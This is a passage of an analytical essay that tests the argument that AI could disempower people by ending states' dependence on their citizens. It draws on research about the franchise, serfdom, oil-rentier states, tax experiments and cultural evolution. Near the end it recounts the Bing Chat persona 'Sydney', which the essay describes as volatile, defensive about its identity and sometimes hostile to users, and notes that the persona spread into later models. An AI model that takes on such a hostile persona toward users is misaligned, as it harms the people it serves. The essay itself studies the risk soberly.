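In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Scheve and Stasavage explained this mainly through ideas of fairness. Governments were sending poor men to the trenches while factory owners stayed at home and profited from war orders. Campaigners demanded a "conscription of wealth" to match the conscription of men, which was hard to refuse. If Scheve and Stasavage are right, being useful helped soldiers partly by giving them a moral claim that other people accepted. Unlike a pure bargain, that claim could outlast the state's need for soldiers.

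### The vote as a promise

The spread of the vote had causes besides military service. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson asked why rich men would share power with poor ones when they could have calmed them with bread or money. They argued that the poor could threaten revolution only occasionally, for example during a bad harvest or after a lost war. Once the danger passed, the rich would have no reason to keep helping, and the poor knew it. Giving the poor the vote made a promise of continued help believable.

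A simplified calculation shows how this works. Suppose aid is worth 1 to the poor in each year they receive it, and they value each year at 90% of the year before. Aid that continues forever is then worth 10. If the rich pay only in years when revolt is possible, and this is true in a share q of future years, then a promise made during a crisis is worth:

1 + 9q

Suppose also that a revolution would be worth 5 to the poor, after subtracting the destruction it would cause. If revolt is possible in one year out of ten, the promise is worth only 1.9, so they revolt unless they get the vote. If it is possible in eight years out of ten, the promise is worth 8.2, so they accept the money without the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson used this logic to explain why imperial Germany, with its large and well-organised socialist movement, built a welfare state before it became a democracy.

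If the model is right, rights can be most valuable to people whose leverage is temporary. By that reasoning, workers who expect AI to replace them would do better to demand permanent rights now than higher pay. But in the 2000 model the rich can't take the vote back. Acemoglu and Robinson dropped this assumption a year later in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, where the rich can stage a coup, and democracy lasts only if a coup would do them too much harm or bring them too little gain.

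In *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014), Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen tested whether the threat of revolution led governments to widen the vote. They needed a measure of threat that a country's own politics had not caused, so they used revolutionary events in neighbouring countries. Between 1820 and 1938, European governments were more likely to widen the vote after such events nearby. Aidt and Jensen also found some evidence that war led to reform, but little that economic development did.

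In *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), Aidt and Raphaël Franck studied the Swing riots of 1830 and 1831, when English farm labourers smashed threshing machines and burned hayricks. They counted the riots within ten kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies and found that those with more riots nearby later elected more supporters of parliamentary reform. Parliament passed the Great Reform Act in 1832.

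The labourers had lost work to machines but still frightened voters into supporting reform, so people can have political influence after employers stop needing them. But they gained very little from it. The Act gave the vote mainly to middle-class householders, and the authorities hanged nineteen rioters and transported nearly 500 to Australia.

In a 2019 study of the crucial Commons vote of March 1831, which reformers won by 302 to 301, Aidt and Franck found that peaceful campaigning and members' own electoral interests mattered as well as fear. Unrest in towns had some influence on members, but rural unrest did not. Because the majority was a single vote, any of these influences could have decided the result, so it is hard to say how much the threat of unrest contributed.

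### Competition between states

Duvenaud's explanation relies more on competition than on fear. In his account, countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power ended up with better armies and more productive economies, and their rivals had to do the same or fall behind.

*Anarchy as Architect*, by Morgan MacInnes and co-authors (International Studies Quarterly, 2024), argues more generally that competition strongly influences how well states treat people, because "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". Competition has at times favoured broad education and political rights. But an invention that looks beneficial can leave people worse off if it gives an advantage to states that treat them unequally.

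According to *Technological Change and the International System*, which examined two centuries of data, countries adopted new technologies faster when power was spread among more states, because their leaders worried about attack or coercion. A government that fears its neighbours is therefore unlikely to keep soldiers or officials for the public's benefit if machines do their jobs better.

This competitive pressure has limits, however. A badly organised principality in 1600 might have disappeared within a generation, but since 1945 very few states have lost their independence through conquest. A rich country today can run an inefficient health service or keep a large farming population for decades. Competition would force states to replace people only if the disadvantage of keeping them were large and came quickly, as it might in a war between automated armies.

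### Needed and unfree

Rulers and employers badly needed serfs, as they did enslaved plantation workers, and kept both without rights. In *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970), the economist Evsey Domar argued that free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work cannot all exist together. If land is plentiful, free peasants can farm for themselves, so none will work for a landlord at a wage that leaves him a profit. The landlord can then survive only by forcing peasants to stay.

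Domar's main example was Russia. In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, the state needed cavalry for its wars and paid the horsemen with land, which was worthless to them without people to farm it. As the country expanded, peasants could leave for new territory in the south and east. The state gradually restricted their movement, and a law code of 1649 bound them to the land permanently. Tilly's mechanism begins with the same military need, but in Russia that need led to serfdom.

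The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Western Europe's population in the fourteenth century. English landowners tried to hold wages down by law, but workers could slip away to another lord or a town that paid more, and serfdom gradually disappeared.

Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky explained both outcomes with one model in *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011). When workers are scarce, what they produce sells for more, which gives employers a stronger reason to use force. But scarcity also gives workers better alternatives, which makes force less worthwhile. Coercion increases if the first effect is larger. American cotton is an extreme case of the first effect. As demand for cotton grew, the enslaved population of the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly four million in 1860, and slaveholders used law and violence to prevent escape.

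Democracies can also fail to reward the people they need. French women filled factory jobs during the First World War, but the Senate rejected women's suffrage in 1922, and women did not get the vote until 1944. Black Americans served in both world wars while southern states kept most of their Black citizens from voting.

People whom states needed got more when they threatened to withhold something or cause disruption. In 1941, as American factories prepared for war, the union leader A. Philip Randolph threatened to lead 100,000 people in a march on Washington. President Roosevelt responded by banning racial discrimination in the defence industries, and Randolph called off the march. The country had needed Black workers for years, but Roosevelt issued the ban only after Randolph's organisation put pressure on him.

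Being needed by a state therefore helps people only when they can refuse, leave or revolt, and the ruler wants to avoid the harm this would do. This weakens the disempowerment argument in one respect, since a state that no longer needed people would also lose a motive for slavery and forced labour. It might leave them alone. But they would still need land, food and energy, so being left alone would help them little if someone else wanted those too.

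### Schools and two Asian democracies

Kulveit and colleagues say that universal schooling and broad political participation can be understood as necessary responses to states' dependence on their citizens. Their sources for this are Agustina Paglayan's *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022) and a 2021 paper on violent conflict and state capacity in Sub-Saharan Africa.

Paglayan argued instead that rulers expanded primary education after mass violence frightened them, because they wanted to teach obedience. She found that primary schooling in Europe and Latin America tended to grow after civil wars. Her closest study was of Chile, where the government put down a revolt in 1859 and then built up schooling in the rebel provinces. Officials intended this to instil respect for authority, not to offer a concession.

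A government that fears rebellion needs obedience, but calling this dependence stretches the idea until almost anything a state does counts as a response to need. The motive also matters for AI, because if states had built schools mainly to get skilled workers, automation would remove the reason to keep them. If rulers wanted obedience, they might keep the schools and change what they teach, or find that surveillance secures obedience more cheaply.

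Kulveit and colleagues also say that autocracies had to invest in education and in "civic empowerment through rule of law", and that this substantially drove the transition to democracy in countries such as South Korea and Taiwan. They cite no source for this. Education probably did help. Students led many of South Korea's protests, and office workers joined them in 1987.

The part about the rule of law fits Taiwan and South Korea badly. Taiwan was under martial law from 1949 to 1987. South Korea's military rulers governed for years by emergency decree, and in 1980 their troops killed at least 160 people while crushing an uprising in Gwangju. Both governments also depended on the United States, which had reasons to want reform by the 1980s, and South Korea was about to host the 1988 Olympics.

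Choosing two successes also leaves out the countries where dependence on skilled workers did not bring democracy. Singapore has one of the best-educated populations in the world, and the same party has governed it since 1959. China has educated hundreds of millions of people and built an advanced economy without allowing competitive national elections. Autocracies have evidently been able to depend on skilled workers for a long time.

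### What AI would take away

The history above mostly concerns people the state needed in large numbers. Kulveit and colleagues also emphasise people inside the state, because a government can act only through those who carry out its orders.

Soldiers and police restrain a government in two ways. A ruler who harms the groups they come from risks a coup, or a revolt that troops do nothing to stop. Units and individuals can also refuse particular orders. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of them acted slowly and avoided using force, and legislators got inside and voted the decree down within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it credited the quick vote partly to citizens who had resisted and to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

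Soldiers who refuse to attack protesters can stop a government only if enough others refuse too. In May 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The army replaced and imprisoned him, and other officers led the attack. Autonomous weapons remove even the uncertainty about whether troops will obey, since, unlike soldiers, they have no family among the protesters. Developers could design them to refuse illegal orders, but the government buying them would have to want that feature.

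As with the ownership of machines, the first result would probably be a concentration of power, because weapons that obey every order benefit whoever gives the orders. People as a whole would lose control only if the leaders also came to depend on AI. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is, but this is a further step that has little to do with soldiers refusing orders.

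Officials also use judgement in applying rules. A welfare officer may notice a typing error on a claimant's form and correct it. In 2015, Australia began to automate its search for overpaid benefits in a scheme known as Robodebt. The system treated people's annual income as if they had earned it in equal fortnightly amounts, which was often false for people with irregular work. It issued as many letters in a week as staff had previously handled in a year. By the time the government ended the scheme, it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 430,000 people.

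Robodebt used simple arithmetic, not AI, and a more capable system might have spotted the mistake. Robodebt's victims also got redress through courts, journalists and a public inquiry, all of which depended on people. But human discretion has a poor record too. Registrars in the American South used it to fail Black citizens on literacy tests and keep them from voting. Automation would have prevented some of that abuse, though it would also have removed the chance for officials to show mercy.

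Kulveit and colleagues also expect that, if AI drafts and interprets legislation, laws will become too complex for citizens to follow without AI assistance. Most people already need a lawyer for anything complicated, so an AI that explains a tenancy agreement for almost nothing would help many of them. Relying on AI would become a problem once nobody, including judges, could check its explanations.

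Governments have several reasons to accept automation. Automated administration is cheaper and works through the night, and military rivals may adopt it first. It also offers more control, because AI officials that work as intended don't take bribes, build their own power bases or object on principle. An honest government would want the first two qualities, but a dishonest government that adopted the same systems would also get officials who don't object on principle.

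People who have lost other kinds of influence over the state can still revolt, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to let states predict unrest and stop it before it has much effect. This would weaken the leverage that helped even unemployed labourers in 1831. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan examined 323 campaigns against governments and occupiers between 1900 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. This was partly because large peaceful movements were better at persuading soldiers and officials to change sides, and a state that runs on machines would have fewer of them to persuade.

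Wiblin asked Duvenaud why people without jobs would lose power, since they would have more time to protest and AI to help them organise. Duvenaud answered that governments would crack down for that very reason. He said a state can tolerate blocked roads when most people have to be at work, but perhaps not when 30% or 40% of them are free every day. Today it also has to let people move around freely so they can get to work. His answer assumes that the government would win the confrontation, which is plausible if its forces are automated but doubtful otherwise.

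States could also become too weak to protect anyone. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025) builds on Acemoglu and Robinson's idea that liberty survives in a "narrow corridor" between a state that dominates society and one that cannot govern it. Artificial general intelligence could push countries out of the corridor on either side, by expanding state surveillance and control or by eroding the state's legitimacy. Limiting the state's powers in order to protect citizens from it could therefore leave it too weak to govern.

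### Whether rights outlast the need for people

States already spend heavily on people whose work they don't need. Pensioners are the largest group, and voting is probably only part of the reason, though old people vote in large numbers and younger people expect to become old. Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin compared 142 countries between 1960 and 1990 and found that democracies and dictatorships with similar incomes and age structures spent similar amounts on pensions (*Do Democracies Have Different Public Policies than Nondemocracies?*, 2004). Even an undemocratic government can have a political reason to look after people who have stopped working. Bismarck introduced old-age and disability insurance in Germany in 1889 to draw workers away from socialism.

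American Civil War pensions are a clearer case of a benefit outlasting the original need. In 1890, 25 years after the war, Congress extended pensions to Union veterans with disabilities unrelated to their service. The army no longer needed these men, but both parties wanted their votes. By 1910, according to Theda Skocpol's *Protecting Soldiers and Mothers* (1992), more than a quarter of American men over 65 were receiving a federal pension. The veterans' moral claim from the war survived because they could still vote, but it did not help most of the other elderly poor.

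Disabled people have had less electoral weight, and their history shows that protection can grow substantially without economic need but can also disappear quickly. In the United States, decades of campaigning by disabled people and their families led to the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, which banned discrimination against them in employment and public services. In Nazi Germany, propaganda portrayed disabled people as a useless expense, and the regime gassed about 70,000 of them in 1940 and 1941. Hitler halted the gassings after relatives and clergy protested, but staff kept killing patients by starvation and with drugs. The government was at war and had reason to avoid angering the relatives, because it still needed their work and loyalty.

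These examples offer only limited comfort, because pensioners and disabled people live among workers, soldiers and taxpayers who love them or expect to join them. If AI replaces nearly everyone, those allies will lose their leverage at the same time.

The decline of the mass army is a partial test of what happens when states need a whole population less for one purpose. Since 1970, the great powers have needed far fewer soldiers, yet democracies have not taken the vote away from people they no longer conscript. Switzerland gave women the vote in national elections in 1971, and many countries lowered the voting age to 18 around the same time. But taxes on the rich fell, and the top US income tax rate dropped from 70% in 1980 to 28% in 1988. Scheve and Stasavage think the end of mass warfare removed the best argument for high rates, though slower growth and a change in economic ideas may explain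 some of the fall.

Rights written into constitutions have lasted longer than a share of the money, at least where people kept the vote. But these governments still needed their citizens to work and pay taxes, and still relied on human soldiers and officials to carry out their orders. The record is good evidence that rights can last for decades after a state stops needing its people in one way. It is much weaker evidence about a state that no longer needs them at all, where those who want to remove a right could do it without anyone's help.

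## Taxes, oil money and accountability: cross-country statistics and field experiments

States also need money, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that revenue from AI could end states' dependence on taxpayers. This claim is easier to test than most of their case because some governments already live on money that doesn't come from their citizens. Since the 1970s, political scientists have studied how oil revenue affects politics.

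### Why taxpayers might get a say

The political scientist Margaret Levi argued in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) that no government can afford to collect taxes by force alone. Governments rely on what she called quasi-voluntary compliance, in which people choose to pay but know they may be penalised if they don't. In her account, people keep paying if they think the government will keep its promises and their neighbours are paying too. A ruler who wants more money therefore has a reason to offer something in return, such as a say in how the state spends it.

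Offering people a say in return for tax doesn't work equally well with everyone. When citizens in Sierra Leone took part in local budgeting by phone, the government gained legitimacy, but only supporters of the ruling party became more willing to pay tax, according to *Can participatory budgeting build government legitimacy and tax revenues in weak states?*, a summary from the International Growth Centre. People who distrusted the government took part but were no more willing to pay.

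A ruler with income from sources other than taxes can avoid bargaining with taxpayers. Writing about Iran in 1970, Hossein Mahdavy used the term "rentier state" for a state that receives large payments from abroad. Hazem Beblawi narrowed the definition in *The Rentier State* (1987), which he edited with Giacomo Luciani. He added that the money must go directly from foreigners to the state, and that only a few people can be involved in producing it, while everyone else spends or distributes it. Oil fits this definition well. Farm exports such as coffee generally don't, as Ross (2001) points out in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, because they employ many people and private sellers usually receive the money.

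Oil money could protect a ruler in several ways. He can tax people lightly, so they have less reason to ask what he does with their money. He can buy support with jobs and subsidies, or spend more on police and soldiers. Oil may also make a country richer without the growth in schooling and specialised work that tends to make people demand democracy.

Some specialists on the Middle East dispute the part about taxes. Ross cites a study that supports it from Jordan, where foreign aid and money sent home by workers abroad fell in the 1980s and pressure for political representation grew. But he also cites John Waterbury, who saw little evidence that taxation in the region had ever led people to demand an account of how governments used the money. According to Waterbury, harsh taxes caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but not pressure for democracy.

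Kulveit and colleagues apply the theory to AI. If AI does most of the work, it will also generate most of the profits that governments can tax, and governments will have less reason to educate their citizens or keep them productive. In their summary, they write that states funded mainly by such taxes "will have little incentive to ensure citizens' representation". In the body of the paper, they say only that "we might begin to lose" one of the main drivers of democracy. The evidence from oil states supports the second claim much better than the first.

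### The dispute over oil and democracy

Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country's political system from 0 (most authoritarian) to 10 (most democratic) and measured its fuel exports as a share of GDP. He then tested whether countries that exported more fuel had lower scores five years later, controlling for income, the Muslim share of the population, the earlier score and whether the country was rich and Western.

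Each extra percentage point of GDP in fuel exports was associated with a democracy score about 0.035 points lower. Angola, Nigeria and Kuwait had fuel exports worth about 45% of GDP in the mid-1990s, which implies a loss of roughly 1.5 points. Exports of metals and ores had a similar effect, but food exports did not, as the theory predicts.

Ross also calculated what would happen if a country of 20 million people discovered an oil field producing $10 billion a year. Its democracy score would fall by 0.93 points if its initial income were $800 per person, but by only 0.16 if it were $8,000. Ross notes that big discoveries had no visible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States. Much of the difference between the two estimates arises because the field adds $500 per person, which is 38% of the poorer country's new income but only 6% of the richer one's. The calculation therefore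 doesn't show that a rich country would be safe if a single source of money came to dominate its economy, which is what Kulveit and his co-authors expect AI to do.

A more basic problem is that oil states differ from other states in many ways besides oil. The Saudi royal family ruled before anyone found oil there, so comparing Saudi Arabia with Denmark gives little evidence of what oil did. One solution is to compare each country with itself before and after its oil income grew. Statisticians do this with "fixed effects", which remove every difference between countries that stays constant over time. Ross tried it and reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

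In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) mainly compared each country with itself over time, using data going back to 1800. They looked individually at 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. More resource income seemed to go with less democracy in only eight of them and with more democracy in nineteen, while the other 26 showed no clear pattern. In pooled data from 163 countries, higher oil income went with slightly more democracy.

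Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change*, using the same data. They objected that comparing Venezuela with itself cannot show how democratic Venezuela would have become without oil. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil democratized further and faster.

They also thought that Haber and Menaldo had looked at the wrong years. No country produced as much as $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Foreign companies also kept much of the profit until governments nationalised the industry or forced better terms on it. They cite an estimate that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Countries with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate between 1940 and 1980, but after 1980 the countries without oil did so more than twice as often.

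The size of the effect depends heavily on when one assumes it began. Andersen and Ross estimated the effect of a $2,618 rise in a country's oil income per person, a typical amount of variation in their data. Over five years, the country lost about one point on a 100-point democracy scale if the effect began in 1980, and 4.7 points if it began in 1984. Choosing the starting year after seeing the data can produce a false finding, but they tried every second year and found that oil had a significant negative effect for each starting year tested from 1982 to 1990.

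They admit they cannot prove that state control of oil profits caused the change. The years after 1980 also include one exceptional wave of democratisation, in Latin America, Eastern Europe and Africa, so the finding may partly reflect the particular reasons a few dozen oil-rich autocracies missed it.

Researchers still disagree about whether oil income hinders democracy. In *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent used several measures of democracy and found no robust long-run effect of oil income on any of them. In a review, Ross (2013) defended the narrower claim that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. This claim has the best support, but it only concerns countries that are already undemocratic. Andersen and Ross note that other studies find no average effect of oil income on democracies.

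### What governments receive

Most of these studies measured how much oil a country produced or exported, but the theory is about how much money reaches the government. Across the eighteen countries for which Haber and Menaldo had figures on both, the correlation between the two was only 0.65.

Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2014) tested the theory more directly in *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy*, using a new dataset from the International Centre for Tax and Development (ICTD) that covers 1990 to 2010. Official statistics often count an oil company's corporation tax as tax revenue, just like a nurse's income tax. Prichard and his co-authors counted all revenue from natural resources as non-tax revenue, whatever its legal name.

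In 29 countries, ordinary taxes brought in less than 60% of government revenue on average. Of these, only Botswana, Venezuela and Timor-Leste were democracies for the period as a whole, even under a very generous definition. More careful tests also found that countries became less democratic as non-tax revenue grew, and this held across several statistical methods. In the version published in 2018, the researchers concluded that government revenue drove the effect, rather than the value of the resources themselves.

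The results for taxes were weaker. Higher taxes were sometimes associated with more democracy and sometimes had no clear effect. Dom (2018) found a positive link between tax revenue and accountability in sub-Saharan Africa, mainly for direct taxes such as income tax, which people can see themselves paying.

This imbalance matters for the disempowerment argument, which depends on both halves of the theory. If easy money causes harm by paying for patronage and police, a democracy might limit the damage with strict spending rules. But those rules would not replace citizens' ability to withhold taxes, if that ability is what protects them. The cross-country evidence supports the easy-money explanation better than the tax explanation, for which the best evidence comes from a city in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

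### Two dollars a year in Kananga

In 2015, the province around Kananga, a city of about a million people, lost a diamond-rich territory when Congo redrew its internal borders, and provincial revenue fell by 40%. To replace the lost money, the governor turned to an existing property tax that officials had never seriously tried to collect from ordinary households.

For the experiment in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel 2020), the government agreed to choose at random which neighbourhoods its tax collectors would visit first. In 2016, collectors went from door to door, wrote a taxpayer number on each house and asked the owner to pay. Most owners owed about $2 a year, roughly one day's income for a typical household. In neighbourhoods with collectors, 11.6% of owners paid, compared with 0.1% in those without.

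Weigel then recorded who came to public meetings with officials or handed in a written assessment of the government. Taking part cost people about a day's household income in travel and lost time. Participation was about 5 percentage points higher in the taxed neighbourhoods, an increase of 31%, which implies a rise from about 16% to 21%. The effect did not appear to fade over the following months.

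People on the register were more likely to take part, but those who took part were not especially likely to have paid. Many speakers threatened to leave their tax unpaid. One complained that the government did nothing about the erosion endangering the neighbourhood, and asked why anyone should pay. Weigel thinks this bargaining explains the results best. He also found some support for another explanation, that seeing tax collectors at work convinced people that the government was more capable than they had thought, and so more worth talking to.

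The two explanations have opposite implications for a state funded by AI revenue. If people speak up because they can refuse to pay tax, they lose that leverage when the state no longer wants their money. If they speak up because the state looks rich and competent, they should do so more often when it has large AI revenues. Weigel's evidence favours the first, more pessimistic explanation but doesn't rule out the second.

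The experiment also has limits unrelated to AI. It compared people the state taxed with people it didn't, so it didn't directly test the effects of oil money. It measured what citizens did but not whether the government, which Weigel describes as autocratic in practice, gave them anything. The ICTD notes that 75% of those who attended the meetings were men. It also points out that a sales tax may provoke fewer demands than a collector at the door because it is hidden in the price of goods such as soap.

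### Windfalls in Indonesia and Brazil

In *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013), Laura Paler compared taxes with windfall revenue in an Indonesian district. She couldn't change how the district raised its money, so she varied which source people had in mind. Her team ran a public information campaign with 1,863 citizens, telling some mainly about the taxes that people like them paid and others mainly about the revenue the district received from outside. Those told about taxes were more willing to monitor the government and to take political action against the incumbent. But when Paler also told people how the district spent its budget, the source of the money mattered much less.

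This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to preserve accountability without taxes, since publishing accounts is easier than preserving jobs. But it concerns attention over a short period, and the people in the windfall group were still taxpayers, regardless of what the campaign had reminded them of.

*The Political Resource Curse* (2013), by Fernanda Brollo, Tommaso Nannicini, Roberto Perotti and Guido Tabellini, examines how governments behave when they receive money from elsewhere, which neither experiment shows. Brazil's federal government gives each town a grant that jumps when its population crosses certain thresholds, so two towns of nearly the same size can receive very different amounts. The economists compared towns just above and below these thresholds and used federal audits to measure corruption. A 10% larger grant raised the share of towns with corruption by about five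 percentage points, and the share with serious corruption by about seven. Mayors also faced less educated challengers and were more likely to win re-election.

Their explanation is that a bigger budget lets a mayor steal more without voters noticing any decline in services. They did not compare grants with an equal amount of local tax revenue, so the study shows the effect of adding outside money, not of replacing taxes with it. Brazilian voters also kept their elections throughout, though they lost some of their ability to use them well.

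All three studies tested a different change from the one AI would bring. Weigel followed people whom the state began to tax, Paler reminded people of taxes, and the Brazilian towns received money on top of what they already raised. No experiment has followed people who were used to paying for their government and then stopped.

### Norway, Botswana and the Gulf

Norway and Botswana are the usual examples of countries that handled resource wealth well, and van der Ploeg (2011) names both in *Natural Resources*, a review of the economics. Both countries held elections before the money came. All Norwegian adults could vote by 1913, and oil production began in 1971. Botswana held its first general election in 1965, became independent in 1966 and found its first big diamond deposit in 1967.

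Norway is a weaker counterexample than it looks, because it never stopped taxing its citizens. It saves most of its oil money in a national fund, spends a small part each year and pays for most public services with ordinary taxes. It is not among the 29 countries where those taxes brought in less than 60% of revenue. Norway shows that a country with large oil revenues can stay democratic while it still depends on its taxpayers.

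Botswana is harder for the theory to explain. Its mineral exports were worth 35% of GDP in Ross's figures, the highest share in the world, and the government relied on them heavily. Yet in 2024 voters were still able to remove the party that had governed since independence. But Botswana is one small country, and that party had won every election for the previous 58 years.

Before oil, the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar needed money from local merchants and had to listen to them. Jill Crystal, whose 1990 study Ross cites, found that oil made the rulers less accountable to the merchants. In her account, the merchant families gave up their political role in return for a share of the new wealth. This is very close to relative disempowerment, because the merchants became richer while the rulers stopped needing their consent.

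Ordinary citizens also did well. Gulf governments provide free healthcare and schooling, cheap energy and many public jobs. When protests spread through the Arab world in 2011, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion in new spending on housing, wages and benefits, but did not offer an elected parliament. The rulers evidently cared whether their citizens were content, even though they did not need their taxes.

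It is therefore a mistake to treat oil states as examples of mass poverty. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as rentier states and says that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. The World Bank classes Saudi Arabia and Oman as high-income countries, and many of the poorest people in both are foreign workers, not citizens. The claim is closer to the truth for Venezuela, where a 2021 national survey put about three-quarters of people in extreme poverty. But that poverty followed a collapse in oil income and years of hyperinflation, so it does not show that a rentier state has no reason to look after people while it is rich.

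Oil states also differ from the state that Kulveit and colleagues imagine because they still need people. They need foreign buyers, and when the oil price falls they can need money from their own citizens. Saudi Arabia introduced a value-added tax of 5% in 2018 and tripled it in 2020. Saudis got no vote in exchange, which counts against the idea that taxation brings representation. Oil states also need workers. Roughly nine in ten residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are foreigners. They work without political rights, and for decades their employers could stop them from changing jobs, so, like serfs and conscripts, they gained little from being needed.

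### AI profits as a tax base

Like oil, AI could let a small number of people generate a great deal of revenue. But oil revenue in a rentier state goes first to the government, while AI profits would go first to companies, which the government would have to tax.

Whether the oil analogy works could depend on who gets the profits from AI. In Andersen and Ross's data, oil did not hold back democracy while private companies kept much of the profit. On that evidence, AI profits that stay with companies would not create a rentier state, although they could give the owners a great deal of political influence. If the government took a large share of those profits to support people without work, its finances would start to look more like Kuwait's, because it would no longer need those people's money.

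The earlier example of twenty households shows how far the tax base could shift. Suppose the government needs to raise 30 from a total income of 100. At first, it taxes wages at 40% and capital income at 15%. After automation, it keeps the wage tax at 40% and raises the tax on capital income to about 29.5%, which brings in the same 30.

| Households | Share of all tax before automation | Share of all tax after automation |
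|---|---|---|
| Five with no capital | 20% | 2% |
| Thirteen with some | 56% | 23% |
| Two with most | 24% | 75% |

Eighteen of the twenty households used to pay three-quarters of the state's costs and now pay a quarter. The government still depends on taxpayers, but now mainly on the other two. In Levi's theory, rulers make concessions to the people whose money they need, especially if those people can move it elsewhere. An oil well can't be moved, but Irwin and his co-authors note that multinational companies can shift the ownership of software and other intangible assets to low-tax countries. The owners of AI might therefore bargain for a larger say in government than any oil company has in Saudi Arabia.

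Ireland is a mild example of this today. Corporation tax brings in more than a quarter of its tax revenue, and a few American companies pay much of that corporation tax. Irish governments have worked hard to accommodate those companies. Ireland is still a healthy democracy, in which most adults work and pay income tax.

If the state taxed purchases instead of profits, everyone would still pay tax. But households living on a state allowance would only be returning money the state had given them, so they could not put pressure on the state by threatening to withhold it.

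### What to expect in a rich democracy

The best-supported effect of oil money is to help existing autocracies survive. Established democracies have taken in large amounts of it without any clear harm to their elections, and Botswana kept its elections while depending on minerals much more heavily than Norway depended on oil. The oil evidence therefore does not predict that a country like Germany or Canada would lose its elections because AI profits funded its government.

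A decline in the quality of government is more likely. The studies from Indonesia and Brazil suggest that voters would watch public spending less closely and politicians would waste or steal more of it. Publishing clear accounts should help voters keep track of spending. Autocracies that earn large revenues from AI would probably become harder to remove, and this prediction has the most evidence behind it.

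Oil money, like the decline of the mass army, removed only one of the ways governments depend on their citizens. Rich democracies with oil still needed most adults to work and pay tax, and Gulf rulers who didn't need their citizens' taxes still recruited soldiers and officials from among them. If one kind of dependence can make up for the loss of another, losing the last kind could do far more damage than losing any of the earlier ones.

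## Culture: evolutionary theory and experiments with AI-made content

Ideas depend on people too, because an idea that nobody remembers or repeats disappears. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence has kept culture roughly compatible with human welfare, much as the need for soldiers and taxes restrained governments. They use "culture" to cover beliefs, values and everyday practices as well as art and media.

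Culture has no equivalent of the oil states, but researchers can give AI some of the tasks that people do in a culture, such as choosing between two texts or passing on a story, and see what changes.

### Ideas that needed living hosts

The theory comes from Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who argued in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985) that culture evolves somewhat the way species do. People learn most of what they know from others, and they tend to copy what is common, what successful people do, and what works when they try it. Ideas that people copy more often become more common, whether or not anyone planned it.

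An idea can spread even if it harms those who hold it. Children get their genes only from their parents, but they also get ideas from teachers, friends and celebrities, so an idea can gain followers even if they have fewer children or die younger. Kulveit and his co-authors compare useful ideas, such as recipes and ways of settling disputes, to species that help their hosts, and harmful ideas to parasites.

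A parasite that kills its hosts too quickly dies out with them. The Shakers, a Christian sect, forbade their members to have children and so depended entirely on converts. They had several thousand members in the United States in the mid-nineteenth century and now have only a handful.

A simplified example shows how AI could sustain a sect that would otherwise die out. Suppose a sect has 1,000 members, its practices kill 30% of them each year, and every ten members recruit two newcomers a year. The sect shrinks by 10% a year and eventually disappears, after about 3,000 deaths. If chatbots instead recruit 200 newcomers a year, regardless of how many members are alive, membership settles at about 667, after which the practices kill 200 people a year for as long as the chatbots keep recruiting.

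This limit on harm was always loose. Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for centuries, which crippled many women but did not destroy the communities that did it. Competition between communities also works slowly. In 1995, Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used records of warfare in New Guinea to estimate that a useful practice would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way. Over a few decades, people's main protection is their ability to notice that an idea is hurting them and drop it. The cultural argument is therefore more worrying if AI weakens that ability than if it only removes the slow competition between communities.

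Kulveit and colleagues see AI as different from the printing press or the camera because those inventions still needed people to write, choose and understand what they carried, while AI can do all of this itself. They expect people to let AI take over this work because it is cheap, endlessly patient and able to tailor its output to each person. Once enough of a society's conversation passes through AI, anyone who avoids using it will miss part of the culture.

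They distinguish two effects of AI on culture. AI could change which ideas survive, by favouring those that are easy for AI to process and pass on or that benefit AI systems. It could also speed up cultural change, by producing and testing new versions of an idea much faster than people can. Keeping people in charge of the final choice would address the first effect but not the second.

### When models do the choosing

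Their early example of an idea that suits AI is a chatbot persona. In early 2023, some users of Microsoft's Bing Chat met a character that called itself Sydney and was volatile, defensive about its identity and sometimes hostile. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and text about Sydney entered the training data for later models. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company, behaves similarly after a few lines of prompting.

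The Sydney case proves very little, because Sydney became famous when people found it funny or alarming. A model can also imitate Sherlock Holmes, whom human readers made famous, after a few lines of prompting. AI companies now usually adjust their products to prevent Sydney from appearing, so people are also selecting against it. Kulveit and his co-authors say that the harm was small. Better evidence would show models favouring something that people do not.

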